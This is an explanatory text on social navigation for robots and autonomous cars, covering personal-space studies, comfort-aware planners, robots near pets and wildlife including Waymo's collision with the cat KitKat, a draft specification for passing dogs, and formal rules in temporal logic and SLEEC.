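A robot's direction affects people's comfort a good deal. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, the same Eindhoven group found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front, especially if it was a humanoid. In the second experiment of the group's later work, 22 people walked while a wheeled robot 1.2 m tall either came toward them or overtook them. Comfort averaged 5.51 when it approached and 4.55 when it overtook. Neggers and colleagues suggest that people can see where an oncoming robot is going but have to judge one behind them by sound.

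The wheeled robot drove at four speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 m/s, and people generally felt less comfortable as it went faster. The crowd recordings fit this result. In the set with the widest range of robot speeds, clearance increased by about 0.4 m for each additional 1 m/s at low and medium crowd densities, and by about 0.2 m at high density. A robot that speeds up from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s on an uncrowded sidewalk should therefore leave people roughly 0.2 m more space.

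A robot can also be too slow. When it passed at more than 80 cm, people rated 0.35 m/s as less comfortable than 0.8 m/s. They may have found it awkward to wait for the robot to finish its run, or wondered why it was moving so slowly when it could go much faster. Comfort ratings for Pepper had not been lower at the same speed, so this needs another experiment before anyone sets a minimum speed.

The evidence on noise and height is harder to translate into specific distances. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) compared intrusions into personal space by robots and by people, then varied an approaching robot's sound, size and speed. People were more lenient toward the robot than toward a person. The robot could also offset some of the bad impression by using its own features to signal its intent. These findings give designers a reason to test sounds, but they don't provide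 a standard clearance to add for a taller or noisier robot.

Wojcikiewicz and colleagues recount early experiments in which people stood closer to a robot if they had already met it, and slightly farther away if it had a synthetic voice rather than a natural one. Many adults stopped within Hall's personal zone and many children within his social zone, but individuals varied a lot.

Other factors seem to matter less. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which gender, the robot's general type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached had small or inconsistent effects, so there is little reason to have separate settings for men and women. A designer could reasonably start with more clearance behind people, at higher speeds and around children, and let a household reduce it once everyone is used to the robot.

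### Putting comfort into a planner

Social navigation is robot movement that reaches its goal while letting the people nearby reach theirs safely and comfortably. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, write it as an optimization problem. Among the paths that hit nothing, the robot looks for the one with the lowest

path cost + λ × social cost

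where the path cost covers things like travel time, the social cost covers things like intruding on personal space, and λ sets how much the robot will give up for other people's comfort.

Designers often combine a hard boundary close to the person with a cost that fades farther out. In the system that Ginés Clavero, Martín Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation*, built, the robot treats everything within 0.4 m of a person as a solid obstacle. Between 0.4 and 1.2 m it can enter, but at a cost that follows a bell-shaped curve. For someone facing straight ahead, the cost is

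e^(−(x²/2σ_x² + y²/2σ_y²))

where x is the distance in front of the person, y is the distance to the side, and the two σ values set how far the cost spreads each way. Suppose σ_x is 1.2 m and σ_y is 0.6 m. Passing 0.6 m to the side then costs 61% of the maximum, and passing 1.2 m to the side costs 14%. Crossing 1.2 m in front costs 61%, so the robot would rather give a person space ahead than at the elbow. A third value does the same for the space behind, which a designer who has read the Eindhoven results would make fairly large.

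The system changes these shapes with the person's activity. A cook moves back and forth between stove and fridge, so the area the robot tries to avoid stretches sideways along the counter, and the robot passes behind the cook. For someone in a hurry, the area stretches forward. For a person in the bathroom, it grows until it keeps the robot out altogether.

A robot has to come close to a person to hand something over or talk, so Ginés Clavero and colleagues also set aside a "cooperation zone" for this, outside the 0.4 m boundary but within the area the robot otherwise avoids. They compared their system with standard navigation software in 100 simulated approaches to a person. The share of personal-space intrusion fell from about 40% to 8%, and travel time hardly changed. But the robot's average closest distance to the person also fell, from 0.68 to 0.57 m. The cooperation zone apparently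 didn't count as personal space, so much of the improvement comes from how intrusion was defined. The people were also simulated, so the comparison doesn't show whether real people would like how the robot approaches.

### Narrow corridors and frozen robots

In a corridor 1.2 m wide, a robot and an oncoming person, each 0.5 m wide, have only 0.2 m between them as they pass, even if both scrape along the walls. A planner that must always keep 0.4 m from people finds no path and stops the robot, perhaps in the middle of the corridor, where it blocks the person completely.

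A planner with only a soft cost would keep going. The tests in which Pepper passed people suggest that they might tolerate this, since a gap of 0.2 m corresponds to about 5 out of 7 on the comfort curve. But those participants had room to step aside in a corridor 2.2 m wide. The gap is also far below the 0.68 m that the stopping formula requires for the slowest robot, so a moving robot would have to rely on force limits.

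Ideally, the robot waits at the end of the corridor until the person has come through. If they meet halfway, it can pull over against the wall and stop, which leaves the person 0.7 m to walk through. A wheelchair 0.7 m wide would fill that space exactly, so the robot has to back out for a wheelchair user. A designer needs to program these maneuvers because no setting of the comfort distance will produce them.

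A robot can also get stuck where there is plenty of room. Suppose its forecast of a person's position can be off by 0.3 m in either direction for every second it looks ahead. Three seconds out, the person might be anywhere in a strip 1.8 m wide, plus the width of their body. Two people walking side by side then seem to fill a corridor 3 m wide. Every path appears to risk a collision, so the robot stays where it is. Trautman and co-authors called this the freezing robot problem. Better sensors don't solve it, because even knowing exactly where people are now doesn't tell the robot where they will step next.

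Trautman's group replied that the forecast leaves out how people make room for one another. Two pedestrians who meet in a corridor each move over a little, so neither needs to find a path that would be safe if the other ignored them. A robot can plan in the same way by predicting how people will respond to its own moves. If it goes right, the oncoming person will probably drift left, and a gap will open. Mavrogiannis and colleagues call this coupled prediction and planning. Some versions use game theory, and others learn from recordings of people avoiding one another.

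The crowd recordings support the idea that people cooperate with robots. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that pedestrians turned, sped up and slowed down around robots almost as they did around other people. The pedestrians seemed to make small adjustments early, which added up to extra clearance by the time they passed the robot.

It is harder to say how far a robot may rely on people to make room. A toddler, a blind pedestrian or someone reading a message may not do so. A robot that always relies on others to yield can also end up getting through crowds because people are afraid of it. Neggers and colleagues point out that the robots in their experiments moved in a straight line and left all the avoiding to the person, which people might come to resent.

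A robot's path can reasonably depend on people making way for it, but its speed should not. The robot can head for a gap that is likely to open, as long as it is moving slowly enough to stop, or to touch someone harmlessly, if the gap stays closed.

### Showing where the robot is going

People can only make room for a robot if they can tell where it is going. Two pedestrians who meet sometimes both step to the same side, then both step to the other. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe this happening with robots too, when a robot fails to predict a person's movement and makes a surprising move, and the person then reacts unpredictably.

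Roboticists distinguish between legibility, which is how easily an onlooker can infer from a robot's motion what it is about to do, and predictability, which is how well the motion matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose a robot is crossing a lobby toward the left of two neighboring doors. A receptionist who sent it there would expect it to take the straight path. A visitor who doesn't know its errand could more easily tell where it was going if it swung left early, though the receptionist might wonder about the detour. Legibility usually deserves more weight among strangers, because few of them know where the robot is headed.

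In a corridor, legibility mostly means moving over early and clearly. Neggers and colleagues cite research showing that pedestrians watch for possible collisions over roughly the next 4.5 m. If the robot moves half a meter sideways over that distance, its path grows by about 3 cm. If it waits until the last meter, its path grows by about 12 cm, and the person has probably already picked a side. The robot should also stay on its side until the person has passed, since drifting back early makes its intention unclear again.

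*A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially aware robot as one that, among other things, shows its intentions. The robot may do this implicitly, through motion, posture or gaze, or explicitly, through speech, video or gestures. The survey's minimum requirements are to put people's safety first and to keep disturbance, discomfort and confusion low. They don't include showing intentions, but a robot that surprises people will have trouble meeting them.

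None of these signals work for someone who can't see the robot. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other*, on Neggers's doctoral research, reports that a robot becomes less predictable when it starts moving where a person can't see it. A robot parked behind the sofa should therefore make a sound before it moves, or wait until the person turns around.

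## Keeping clear of pets and wild animals

Researchers have to judge a dog's comfort after a robot goes by from its behavior, such as whether it freezes, backs away or refuses a treat. If a robot frightens a dog, the owner may notice only that the dog no longer wants to walk down a certain street, so the manufacturer may not hear about the problem.

The stopping formula doesn't work well for dogs either. A dog can easily run at 5 m/s, about three times the walking speed used for a person in the formula. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, a robot traveling at 1.0 m/s would have to start braking when the dog was 7.5 m away. At 0.3 m/s it would still need 3.3 m. Few homes have that much open floor, so a designer has to assume that a running dog will sometimes reach a moving robot, and make sure the collision doesn't hurt the dog.

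Animals are also low and often out of sight. A laser scanner mounted at knee height will miss a sleeping cat, and cats crawl under sofas and parked cars, where adults almost never go. Animals don't understand turn signals or spoken warnings, and they may not make room for a robot. A dog may stay where it is, bark or give chase, and a cat may go to sleep on the warm machine.

### What the safety standard covers

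The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, groups domestic animals with property as "safety-related objects." A maker who follows it should therefore consider whether the robot could run over a dog's tail. But the category also includes vases, and a maker who thinks of a dog in the same way may prevent injuries without considering whether the robot frightens it. The category doesn't include wild animals. Anyone working from the second edition should check whether it keeps the wording about animals.

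Delivery companies may not think much about animals. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (Zhang and Smith, 2026) cites an operator that says its robots use sensors to look for people, cars and obstacles, which seems to group dogs with obstacles such as trash cans.

### How dogs react to robots

Most dogs seem to cope with delivery robots. In 2023 Väätäjä and co-authors published an online survey of owners whose dogs had met the robots during a grocery delivery trial. About 17% of the 212 dogs reacted badly the first time, for example by barking intensely or retreating. Some continued to dislike the robots, and a few owners began to avoid narrow sidewalks where the robots often drove. One dog went to investigate a parked robot, then became frightened and aggressive when it suddenly drove on.

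Väätäjä and co-authors suspected that the robots' straight paths and abrupt changes in movement were partly to blame, along with each dog's temperament. The survey couldn't test this, because it relied on what owners remembered and nobody had varied how the robots moved.

Dogs tend to take a head-on approach as assertive or threatening, and a curved one as a sign of peaceful intentions. In a first attempt to apply this to robots, Zhang and Smith expected a robot that curved away to upset a dog less than one that drove straight past.

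Zhang and Smith studied an 11-month-old shepherd mix that already froze, barked or backed away when it met delivery robots in the neighborhood. Their robot, a wheeled platform 25 cm long and 18 cm high, moved across the dog's living room at 30 cm/s. In preliminary runs the dog retreated when the robot was about 96 cm away, but in later runs it reacted at about 60 cm, and only by standing up and staring. The researchers used 60 cm as the trigger distance for the curve.

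The robot could only drive straight or stop and turn on the spot, so it approximated the curve with three straight segments of about 31 cm each, turning before, between and after them. Straight and curved passes alternated, and each trial began only after the dog had calmed down. Recovery is the time from when the robot left the dog's view until the dog accepted a treat.

| Trial | Path | What the dog did | Recovery |
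|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Stared and froze, retreated, then approached the robot from behind | 30 s |
| 2 | Curved | Stared and froze, then fled at speed | 37 s |
| 3 | Straight | Stared for about 5 s | 12 s |
| 4 | Curved | Stared and froze, then retreated | 22 s |
| 5 | Straight | Stared for about 1 s | Immediate |
| 6 | Curved | Glanced at the robot | Immediate |

In both of the first two pairs, the dog reacted worse to the curved pass than to the straight one before it. The dog was getting used to the robot, which should have made its second reaction milder, so the result is a little stronger than it first appears.

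Zhang and Smith attribute the dog's reaction to the robot's jerky movement. The curved pass was meant to make the robot's path easy to read, but the robot kept stopping and swiveling, while the straight pass became predictable after a repetition or two. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the dog had longer to get upset because the curved pass took 15.6 seconds and the straight one took 13.3.

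A pilot with one anxious dog can't show which explanation is right. The observer coded the dog's behavior live, without video, and knew which path the robot was taking. The robot was also much smaller and slower than a real delivery robot, and the dog had reacted to real ones for a minute or more. The pilot gives designers a good reason to avoid stop-and-turn maneuvers near dogs, but it couldn't test whether a smooth curve would calm a dog, because the robot couldn't drive one.

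### Mowers, vacuum cleaners and a robot for cats

Robotic mowers are more dangerous than delivery robots because they have blades, and many owners run them at night, when hedgehogs are out. A frightened hedgehog curls up and stays put, which protects it from foxes but not from a mower.

The biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and co-authors tested 18 robotic mower models on dead hedgehogs in 2021. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 grams. Some models did severe damage, while others consistently did none. In a second round of 19 models, published in 2024, the mowers again had to make contact in all but one case, and taller hedgehogs fared better. The group then designed a standard safety test so that manufacturers and consumer magazines can compare mowers. Because dead hedgehogs can't flee or curl up, these experiments measure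 what a mower does on contact, not how often contact happens.

Cologne and some other German cities have banned robotic mowers from running at night. The bans are crude, but they apply to mowers people already own and don't depend on sensors. They protect animals that are active after dark but do little for animals in the grass during the day, such as frogs.

A project by the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel produced LADYBIRD, a prototype vacuum cleaner that stopped when it recognized a ladybug. The rule is easy to program once the robot can tell a ladybug from a red crumb. Someone still has to decide which animals the robot should stop for, since the same household may want it to spare a ladybug and suck up ants. The experts drafting the UN driving rules had the same difficulty deciding about insects.

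People also put robots and animals together on purpose. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes Cat Royale, in which artists and researchers put three cats in a specially built enclosure with a robot arm for six hours a day over twelve days. In more than 500 activities, the arm waved feathers, dragged strings and offered treats. The cats could retreat to high perches and dens. People watched throughout, moderated the robot's choices and recorded each cat's stress on a scale from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified).

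Schneiders and colleagues conclude that designers have to plan the room as well as the robot. This also applies in ordinary homes, where a robot parked in front of a cat's only way out has cornered it, even from two meters away. Cat Royale took eighteen months to prepare and had a robot operator on duty, so it is weak evidence that a robot arm can safely be left alone with a cat.

### The death of KitKat

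At about 11:40 p.m. on October 27, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi was waiting at the curb in San Francisco's Mission District while its passengers got in. KitKat, a tabby that lived in a nearby shop, walked off the sidewalk and sat partly under the car's front right corner. Meg Brigman, who had petted the cat earlier that evening, crouched in front of the car and tried to coax it out, but it moved farther underneath. Brigman stepped back, the car pulled away, and its right rear tire hit the cat, which died soon afterward at an animal clinic. Waymo's report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), gives this sequence and lists the car's speed as 5 mph. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes the shop's security footage, which fits this account.

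In its first public statement, three days after the collision, Waymo said instead that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away." Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a neighborhood news site, that KitKat had been sitting in front of the car for about seven seconds. Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, later told The New York Times that the company had left out the crouching pedestrian because it didn't want to suggest she was to blame.

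An engineer would look for different faults in the two versions. If a cat darts under a moving car, the engineer should check how fast the car reacts. If a cat sits by the bumper for several seconds and then disappears underneath, the engineer should ask why the car behaved as if the cat had gone.

Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local (2025) that the car almost certainly detected the cat, KitKat, in front of it but could not detect or keep track of him underneath. She believes robotaxis lack object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight, which even very young children have. A human driver could have seen the cat go under the car, understood that he was still there, and checked before driving off.

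Cummings's broader claim that self-driving cars "don't have a memory" probably goes too far, since tracking software can keep estimating an object's position once it is out of view. The public evidence doesn't show whether Waymo's software stopped tracking the cat, misclassified it or estimated that it had left. In each case, the car drove off without anyone having seen the cat leave.

Barna confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath and noted that human drivers can't see the road below them either. KitKat's owner and Brigman want Waymo to add sensors there, but industry experts told Mission Local that ones in that spot would quickly get too dirty to work. Keeping a record of the cat would need no new hardware, because the existing sensors already covered the space in front of the bumper.

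The car also failed to respond to a second clue, Brigman crouching to look under it. A driver who sees a stranger do that will normally stop and ask what is wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specializes in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars can follow a police officer's hand signals but that this one probably couldn't recognize that Brigman's crouching might mean trouble. Brigman also had no good way to alert the car. People outside it were supposed to report problems by scanning a QR code and looking up contact details on a web page, which takes longer than a car needs to pull out.

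### How the cars compare with human drivers

Human drivers kill far more animals than robotaxis do. In San Francisco, they kill hundreds each year, according to a spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency cited in The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025). In one week of November 2025, the agency's cooler held 12 cats that cars had probably killed. Across the United States, human drivers probably hit more than a million animals a year.

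Waymo's numbers are far smaller than these. The No Kill Advocacy Center counted at least 14 animal collisions and five deaths from mid-2021 to late 2025 in *Waymo hits a dog*. Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals, six of them domestic, from July 2025 to July 2026, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a reprint of a Daily Mail story.

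But human drivers also cover vastly more miles, so a fair comparison would need the number of animals hit per mile on similar streets. San Francisco doesn't track how many animals cars kill. Since June 2025, companies have no longer had to report every physical contact, so Waymo's counts from before and after that date don't measure the same thing. Waymo's safety record with people, however good, doesn't show how well its cars avoid cats, which are much harder to see.

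Brigman thinks an attentive person would have avoided the collision that killed KitKat. That seems likely, since a woman was kneeling in front of the car. A fleet can be safer on average than human drivers and still make a mistake that few of them would make.

### The later collisions

On November 30, 2025, a Waymo vehicle hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco's Western Addition. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) gives the vehicle's speed as 20 mph and doesn't mention it slowing down.

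A Waymo car hit a dog in San Francisco, and the dog died. In an online post included in KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, a passenger described tapping the screen while the children cried, but finding no way to stop the car. The passenger doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but was sure that one would have responded to a bump followed by screaming.

In other cases the car did react. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026) that a domestic animal ran into a Los Angeles intersection in May 2026, and that the car slowed but still hit it. A month later, a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog ran into the car's front right side and the leash ended up under a tire, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026). Detecting an animal doesn't always prevent a collision. CarExpert reports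 that in May 2023 a Waymo hit a small dog that its software had detected but its human safety driver hadn't seen.

Whether a car can avoid hitting an animal depends largely on its stopping distance. Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs about 15 m to stop from 26 mph, the speed at which a Waymo in Austin hit what appeared to be a cat (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11840*, 2025), but only about 6 m from 15 mph. If an animal steps out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed, however good its sensors are.

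Braking for animals can also endanger people. In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo and a passenger car collided while the Waymo was slowing and changing lanes for a dog. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* lists a minor injury with hospitalization. A car should therefore avoid animals when it can do so safely, but a rule against ever hitting one would be too strict.

### What Waymo and Tesla have said since

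Waymo responded to the pet deaths partly by publishing a description in December 2025 of how its AI predicts what other road users will do (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). Better prediction might help with a dog on the curb, but it would not help with a cat under the car unless the software also kept track of animals it could no longer see.

Tesla's robotaxis have trouble detecting animals at night because they rely on cameras, which need light and contrast. In early October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the main remaining problem at night was avoiding pets, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Popa (2026) notes in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* that Tesla moved its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., still earlier than the midnight closing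 time at launch. Closing early is a sensible use of the operational design domain because it limits how long the cars drive in the dark.

Waymo's newest cars have 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk still rejects lidar and believes cameras can see very well in the dark with the right software.

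Later that month Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers" and said that Tesla had solved the problem and would release an update. Ghanamma notes that Musk gave no timeline or data. Tesla had reported one animal collision the year Waymo reported nine, but its fleet was far smaller and a human was supervising the car involved, so those counts can't show which company's cars are safer for pets.

### A specification for passing a dog

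There is too little evidence to set a standard, so the values below are first guesses for designers to test with real dogs. They are for a wheeled robot that normally travels at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s².

| Part | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Detection | Find a dog, standing or lying down, from 6 m away, by day and by night |
| Trigger distance | Begin slowing and moving over at 5 m |
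| Speed | Reach 0.4 m/s by 2 m from the dog |
| Clearance | Leave 1 m of open space |
| Path | Drive one smooth curve without stopping or turning on the spot |
| Memory | Treat a hidden animal as present until there is evidence that it has left |
| Approaching animal | Stop, switch off moving tools and stay still |

The sixth meter of detection range gives the robot a second to confirm that it has seen a dog. The trigger distance is much longer than the 60 cm in the pilot because this robot is faster. Zhang and Smith's robot moved at 30 cm/s, so it was two seconds away from the dog at 60 cm and about three seconds away at 96 cm. If dogs respond more to how soon a robot will reach them than to how far away it is, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s might alarm one from 3 m away, so it should already be moving aside at that distance.

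The robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop from 0.4 m/s. A dog that gets up and walks toward it at 1 m/s covers 0.7 m in that time. Adding 0.2 m for sensor error gives a clearance of 0.9 m, which the specification rounds up. A running dog would cover that distance much sooner, so the robot also needs soft edges and motors weak enough that a collision at 0.4 m/s does no harm.

Slowing down from 5 m before the dog until 2 m past it delays the robot by about seven seconds. A planner that assigns only five penalty points for passing close to a dog and one for each second of delay would skip the maneuver. The designer has to raise the penalty for passing close or make the clearance a constraint.

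Where there isn't room for 1 m of clearance, the robot should pull over at least 2 m away and let the dog go by. If the dog is asleep in a hallway, the robot can take another route or ask someone for help. When a person is standing near the dog, the robot should assume they are connected by a leash, even if it can't see one, and never drive between them.

After losing sight of an animal, the robot should keep it on the map and stay put until it sees the animal somewhere else, or until a sensor or a person has checked the hiding place. A timer is a poor way to clear the animal from the map, because a cat can sit under a car for an hour. The robot should also stay put while someone is crouching beside it or reaching underneath. These rules will sometimes hold up a robot after the animal has left unseen, so a remote operator needs a camera view or someone on the spot who can look.

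If a dog comes up to sniff the robot, the robot should stop gently and stay still until the dog is at least 2 m away, then start slowly.

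## Writing norms as rules a machine can check

A program that checks a robot's behavior can't use common sense to interpret "leave 1 m of open space", as an engineer can, so someone has to define each word and specify when the rule applies and what cancels it. Even a short norm like "keep well clear of people unless asked to come close" requires several decisions.

### From a sentence to a formula

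Writing a norm as a rule starts with defining its terms. "Clear" can mean the open space between a person's body and the nearest part of the robot, including anything it carries. "Asked" can mean that the robot heard a request from the person it is approaching. If a request from anyone counted, a teenager could send the robot right up to a sleeping grandmother.

"Well clear" needs to be defined as a specific distance. In the Eindhoven corridor experiment, people were very comfortable once the humanoid robot Pepper left them about 66 cm of open space, so 0.7 m is a reasonable start. The request also needs an expiry time, say 60 seconds, because otherwise one "come here" would cancel the rule permanently.

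The rule should apply only while the robot is moving. Otherwise, a parked robot would break the rule whenever someone leaned on it. If someone steps in front of a moving robot and closes the gap, the robot has 3 seconds to open it again. If it can't leave 0.7 m, for example in a narrow corridor, it stops and lets the person pass.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must always, never or eventually happen. In that language, the rule for each person p is

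G( moving ∧ ¬O[0,60] asked(p) ∧ ¬O[0,3] stepped_in(p) ⟹ gap(p) ≥ 0.7 )

G means "at every moment," and O[0,60] means "at least once in the last 60 seconds." The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⟹ mean "and," "not" and "implies." So whenever the robot is moving, the gap must be at least 0.7 m, unless p has asked the robot to come close in the last 60 seconds or stepped into its way in the last 3.

A shorter formula looks as if it would do the same job:

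G( gap(p) < 0.7 ⟹ F[0,3] gap(p) ≥ 0.7 )

F[0,3] means "at some point in the next 3 seconds," so a robot that gets too close has 3 seconds to move away. But a robot traveling at 1 m/s needs only about 2 seconds to pass a bystander, so it could pass people at a distance of 10 cm without breaking this rule. The grace period therefore has to depend on whether the robot or the person moved closer.

The longer formula defines a breach but not how to avoid one, so the planner still has to start braking or turning early enough.

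### Traffic law in temporal logic

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for German highways. They collected rules from the national traffic regulation, an international convention and court decisions. They restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined measurable terms such as "in the same lane," and combined the terms into formulas. Their rule on following distance amounts to

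G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_begins ⟹ safe_distance )

A car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane. That distance depends on both vehicles' speeds and brakes. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has 3 seconds from the start of the cut-in to drop back. If the count could restart at any moment during the cut-in, a vehicle that kept straddling the line would keep resetting it, and the car behind would never have to drop back.

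Maierhofer and colleagues replaced many of the vague words in traffic law with numbers. German drivers may pass slow traffic on the right at a slightly higher speed, which the researchers defined as less than 20 km/h faster. They defined congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each moving at 10 km/h or less.

They then checked the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Some of the other drivers were surely breaking the law, but some of the thresholds may be stricter than those a court would apply. Either way, a car that obeys every formula will leave larger gaps than most drivers around it, and some of them will probably cut in.

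A later paper covers stop signs. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use a formula that amounts to

G( crossing_stop_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light ⟹ O( G[0,3]( line_ahead ∧ standstill ) ) )

If no working traffic light controls the intersection, a car at a stop sign must stand still in front of the line for 3 seconds before crossing it. "Standing still" allows speeds up to 0.1 m/s to account for measurement error, and "in front" means less than 1 m from the line. The 1 m threshold is reasonable, but it means that a cautious driver who waits 1.5 m back and then drives on would break the rule.

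About 90% of the recorded vehicles satisfied this formula, but most of them never passed a stop sign. An "if … then" rule counts as satisfied whenever the "if" part doesn't happen. Suppose 80 of 100 cars never reach the sign and 10 of the other 20 roll through it. Compliance is then 90% among all the cars but only 50% among those that had to stop, and an auditor should ask for the second figure.

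The intersection rules also assume that the car has a clear view, and they leave out pedestrians and cyclists. That omission is a big one for anyone interested in social norms, because many of them concern pedestrians and cyclists.

### Exceptions, and the robot at the curtains

Traffic law is already written down, but for a robot in a nursing home, people first have to agree on the rules, and most of them are not engineers. Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues used a very simple early format in *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*. They stored each norm as a condition paired with an action, separate from the robot's task. For example, if a person is close and blocking the way, the robot stops and asks to pass. Designers could switch each norm on or off, but they had to write any exception into the condition.

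In 2022, Beverley Townsend and co-authors proposed a method for writing rules with explicit exceptions, called SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Philosophers, lawyers, care workers and others agree on principles, list what the robot can do, draft a rule, look for conflicts and revise the draft until none remain. A typical rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless …". Each "unless" introduces a defeater, a stated circumstance that cancels or changes the rule.

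*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Townsend's main example, in which a nursing home resident tells a robot to open the curtains. The robot should obey unless the resident is undressed. In that case, it should keep the curtains closed and explain why, but if the resident is also highly distressed, it should open them.

| Resident's state | What the robot must do |
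|---|---|
| Dressed | Open the curtains |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keep them closed and explain why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open the curtains |

The first defeater protects the resident's dignity, and the second puts relief from distress ahead of it. In logic, the whole rule becomes

(a ∧ d ⟹ o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h ⟹ n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h ⟹ o)

The robot has to sense whether the resident asked it to open the curtains (a), is dressed (d) and is highly distressed (h). From these facts, the formula determines whether the robot must open the curtains (o), not open them (n), or say why (s).

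The rule "Open the curtains unless the resident is undressed" requires opening them when the resident is dressed. Most listeners also take it to mean "if the resident is undressed, don't open them," but Troquard and colleagues argue that this is only a suggestion, which the speaker can withdraw without contradiction by adding another clause. Rule writers should therefore follow every "unless" with an "in which case" clause that states what to do when the exception applies.

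Chains of exceptions are even harder. The robot with the tea might have this rule: "When asked to come close, come close, unless the person is holding a baby, in which case stop 1 m away, unless you are carrying a hot drink, in which case stay where you are." Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as an exception to the one before it, so the hot drink matters only if the person is holding a baby. If an adult without a baby calls the robot while it is carrying tea, the robot comes close.

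*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule language in which the outermost exception that holds determines the response. In that language, the robot would stay where it is. The curtain rule gives the same result either way, so testing it alone would never reveal the difference. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also notes competing readings of "unless," so a team should settle on one before it writes its second rule.

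### Finding rules that conflict

Rules that make sense one at a time can still clash. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from a home-care robot, a wheeled machine with an arm that helps a person with mild impairments. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

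Suppose the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 but may not call before 12:04, so it will break a rule whatever it does. If the alarm sounds at 12:03 instead, the robot can call between 12:04 and 12:05 and obey both rules. A reviewer who tested only the later alarm time would miss the conflict.

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds such cases automatically. It translates the rules into a mathematical model of events and clock ticks, and a program called a model checker then searches it for pairs of rules that the robot can't always obey together. The toolkit also reports redundant rules. For example, "call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm" adds nothing to "call within 2 minutes," but the pair may mean that two people on the team had different deadlines in mind.

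Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together. Designers give it a list of things the robot must never do and things it must still be able to do. In the home-care example, it found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who can't consent to the call. The designers fixed this by applying the ban on calling without consent only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

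Calinescu and colleagues suggest removing the clash with the smoke alarm by cutting the ban on calling from 4 minutes to 1. This works, but the rule then forbids a call for only a minute after the person refuses. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would also remove the conflict, and the refusal would still hold for the full 4 minutes when there is no fire. A tool can find a conflict and check a repair, but people have to choose which repair they want.

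*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a similar check for traffic law, turning each rule into a small state machine with a clock and running several side by side to find conflicts. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so in the worst case the time may grow exponentially with the size of the set.

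### Ranking rules: passing a cyclist

Some conflicts between rules arise from situations on the road, and better drafting can't remove them. For these, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a score for how badly a planned path breaks it, where 0 means full compliance. The score for a speed limit, for example, might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority.

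To choose between two paths, the car compares their scores on the highest-ranked rule. It uses the next rule only if those scores are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second.

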